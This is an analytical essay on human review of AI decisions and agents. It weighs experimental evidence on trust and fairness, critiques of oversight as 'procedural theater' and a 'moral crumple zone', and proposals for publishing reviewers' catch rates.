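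Yurrita and colleagues think the person's role may explain the contrast. In the loan experiment, a person supervised the algorithm and checked cases where it was unsure. In the rental experiment, the algorithm only flagged possible violations, and a person evaluated them and decided. This seems plausible, but the experiments also differed in the kind of decision and in how they measured people's opinions, so confirming it would take a single experiment with both roles.

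The other evidence is mixed. *Ties of Trust* (Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues, 2025) found that people trusted ChatGPT's analysis of political speeches more when they heard that humans had validated it, but the study had only 29 participants. *Balancing automation and discretion* studied 43 people using a public service kiosk and reports no significant differences between AI alone, AI with a supervisor and a human with AI advice. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed even a fairly large effect. In interviews, participants said they wanted human involvement to be meaningful and not symbolic.

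Applying these results to agents requires caution, because a loan application leads to one decision, whereas an agent may take hundreds of actions. "A person reviews the agent's work" could mean that someone approves each action, reads the final product or checks 2% of the runs. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool calls on its public programming interface had a human in the loop in some way, but warned that the model making these estimates often overstated human involvement. An outsider who hears only that a human is in the loop cannot know how much that person checks.

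### When review reassures people without protecting them

Adding a human reviewer may do more for a system's acceptance than for its safety. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* raises this possibility for medical treatments and prison sentences, where people may find the idea of a "human touch" comforting whether or not it improves the decision.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that oversight policies can do harm. People are often unable to catch an algorithm's mistakes, he says, but requiring them to try makes it easier for a government to justify using a flawed system. The agency can point to the reviewer and avoid asking whether it should use the algorithm at all. Green would require agencies to show beforehand that the algorithm is suitable for the job and that the proposed oversight works. Spatola similarly warns that review can become "procedural theater"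 when officials lack the time and incentive to question what they see.

In the loan experiment, oversight did not make the process look fairer. That result does not necessarily count against Green, whose argument also concerns the officials and lawmakers who decide whether to allow a system. A reviewer may satisfy the official who bought the software without impressing a rejected applicant.

A reviewer can also be blamed for a system they had little power to control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the "moral crumple zone". The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* explains that the term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Similarly, the person nearest to the failure takes the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the rest of the system. The same article mentions reports that Amazon requires senior engineers to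 sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. If one of these engineers had forty changes to approve in an afternoon and missed a fault, their name would be on the approval, but whoever set the workload would share the responsibility.

### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer with the authority to stop an agent can prevent real harm even if they miss most of its mistakes. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 actions are harmful and an automated test stops five of them. A reviewer who catches 40% of the rest reduces the number that get through from five to three. But if the organisation drops the test because a person is now checking, six get through, which is more than with the test alone. Green's objection is strongest when review replaces other safeguards or a decision not to use the system, and much weaker when review is added to existing safeguards.

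Human review can also give people someone to appeal to. In 21 interviews with people who had rented out their homes, Yurrita and colleagues found that interviewees wanted help understanding a decision, support in contesting it and clear responsibility for it. Appeals also help the organisation, because they may reveal faults that the first reviewer missed. But a formal right to appeal is not enough. In the loan experiment, participants still felt that Kim had little voice in the process even when Kim could appeal. Exploratory results from that experiment also suggest that involving a person in the original decision does not remove the need for a person to handle the appeal.

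To contest a decision, people need to know enough about how the organisation reached it. Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* that they also need to know why the organisation built and introduced the system. For an agent, that could include who allowed it to make this kind of decision, which actions a person had to approve, and whether anyone approved them.

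A named reviewer can be asked to explain a decision in a sense that an agent can't, since an agent has no job to lose and no duty to the person affected. One reason Imai (2024) gives for keeping people in charge of important decisions is that we may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable". The reviewer should answer only for what they could see and change, and the managers who chose the agent, set the workload and designed the screen should answer for those choices. An organisation that holds only the reviewer accountable has created the crumple zone that Elish describes.

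### Would publishing catch rates help?

If outsiders knew how many mistakes reviewers catch, they could base their trust on that figure instead of on the mere presence of a person. Some evidence suggests they would. *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, by Horvath, James and colleagues, describes an experiment about processing permit applications that varied several features of the service at once. Human involvement increased acceptance, but according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, cost and accuracy had a stronger influence.

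Publishing a catch rate alone could mislead people, because a service with a lower catch rate can still be safer if its agent makes fewer mistakes. People affected by the decisions would need to know how many faulty ones remain after review and how serious they are. They would also need the false-alarm rate, because a reviewer who overturns sound decisions can harm them too.

Measuring these figures well would also take many hours of reviewers' time. To estimate a catch rate of about 70% to within 5 percentage points, an organisation would need around 320 faulty cases with known answers. Judging them would take less than 11 hours at two minutes each, or 160 hours at 30 minutes each. An organisation could also raise its published catch rate by planting obvious faults, so someone independent should choose the cases and make them resemble real faults.

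Organisations whose reviewers catch few faults are the ones that most need to publish their catch rates, but they are unlikely to do so voluntarily because it could reduce trust in them. In the experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), people who read about the risks of delegating government work to AI trusted government less than those who read about human officials. A loss of trust would be justified if reviewers do miss most faults.

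An experiment could test whether publishing reviewers' catch rates helps people judge how much to trust an agent. Researchers would describe the same agent to four groups, saying that it has no reviewer, a reviewer, a reviewer who catches 30% of faults, or a reviewer who catches 90%. If the last two groups trusted the agent equally, the rates would have no more effect than saying its work is reviewed. If the 90% group trusted it clearly more than the 30% group, and the 30% group trusted it less than the group told only that there was a reviewer, then publishing the rates would correct some of the unearned reassurance that worries Green.
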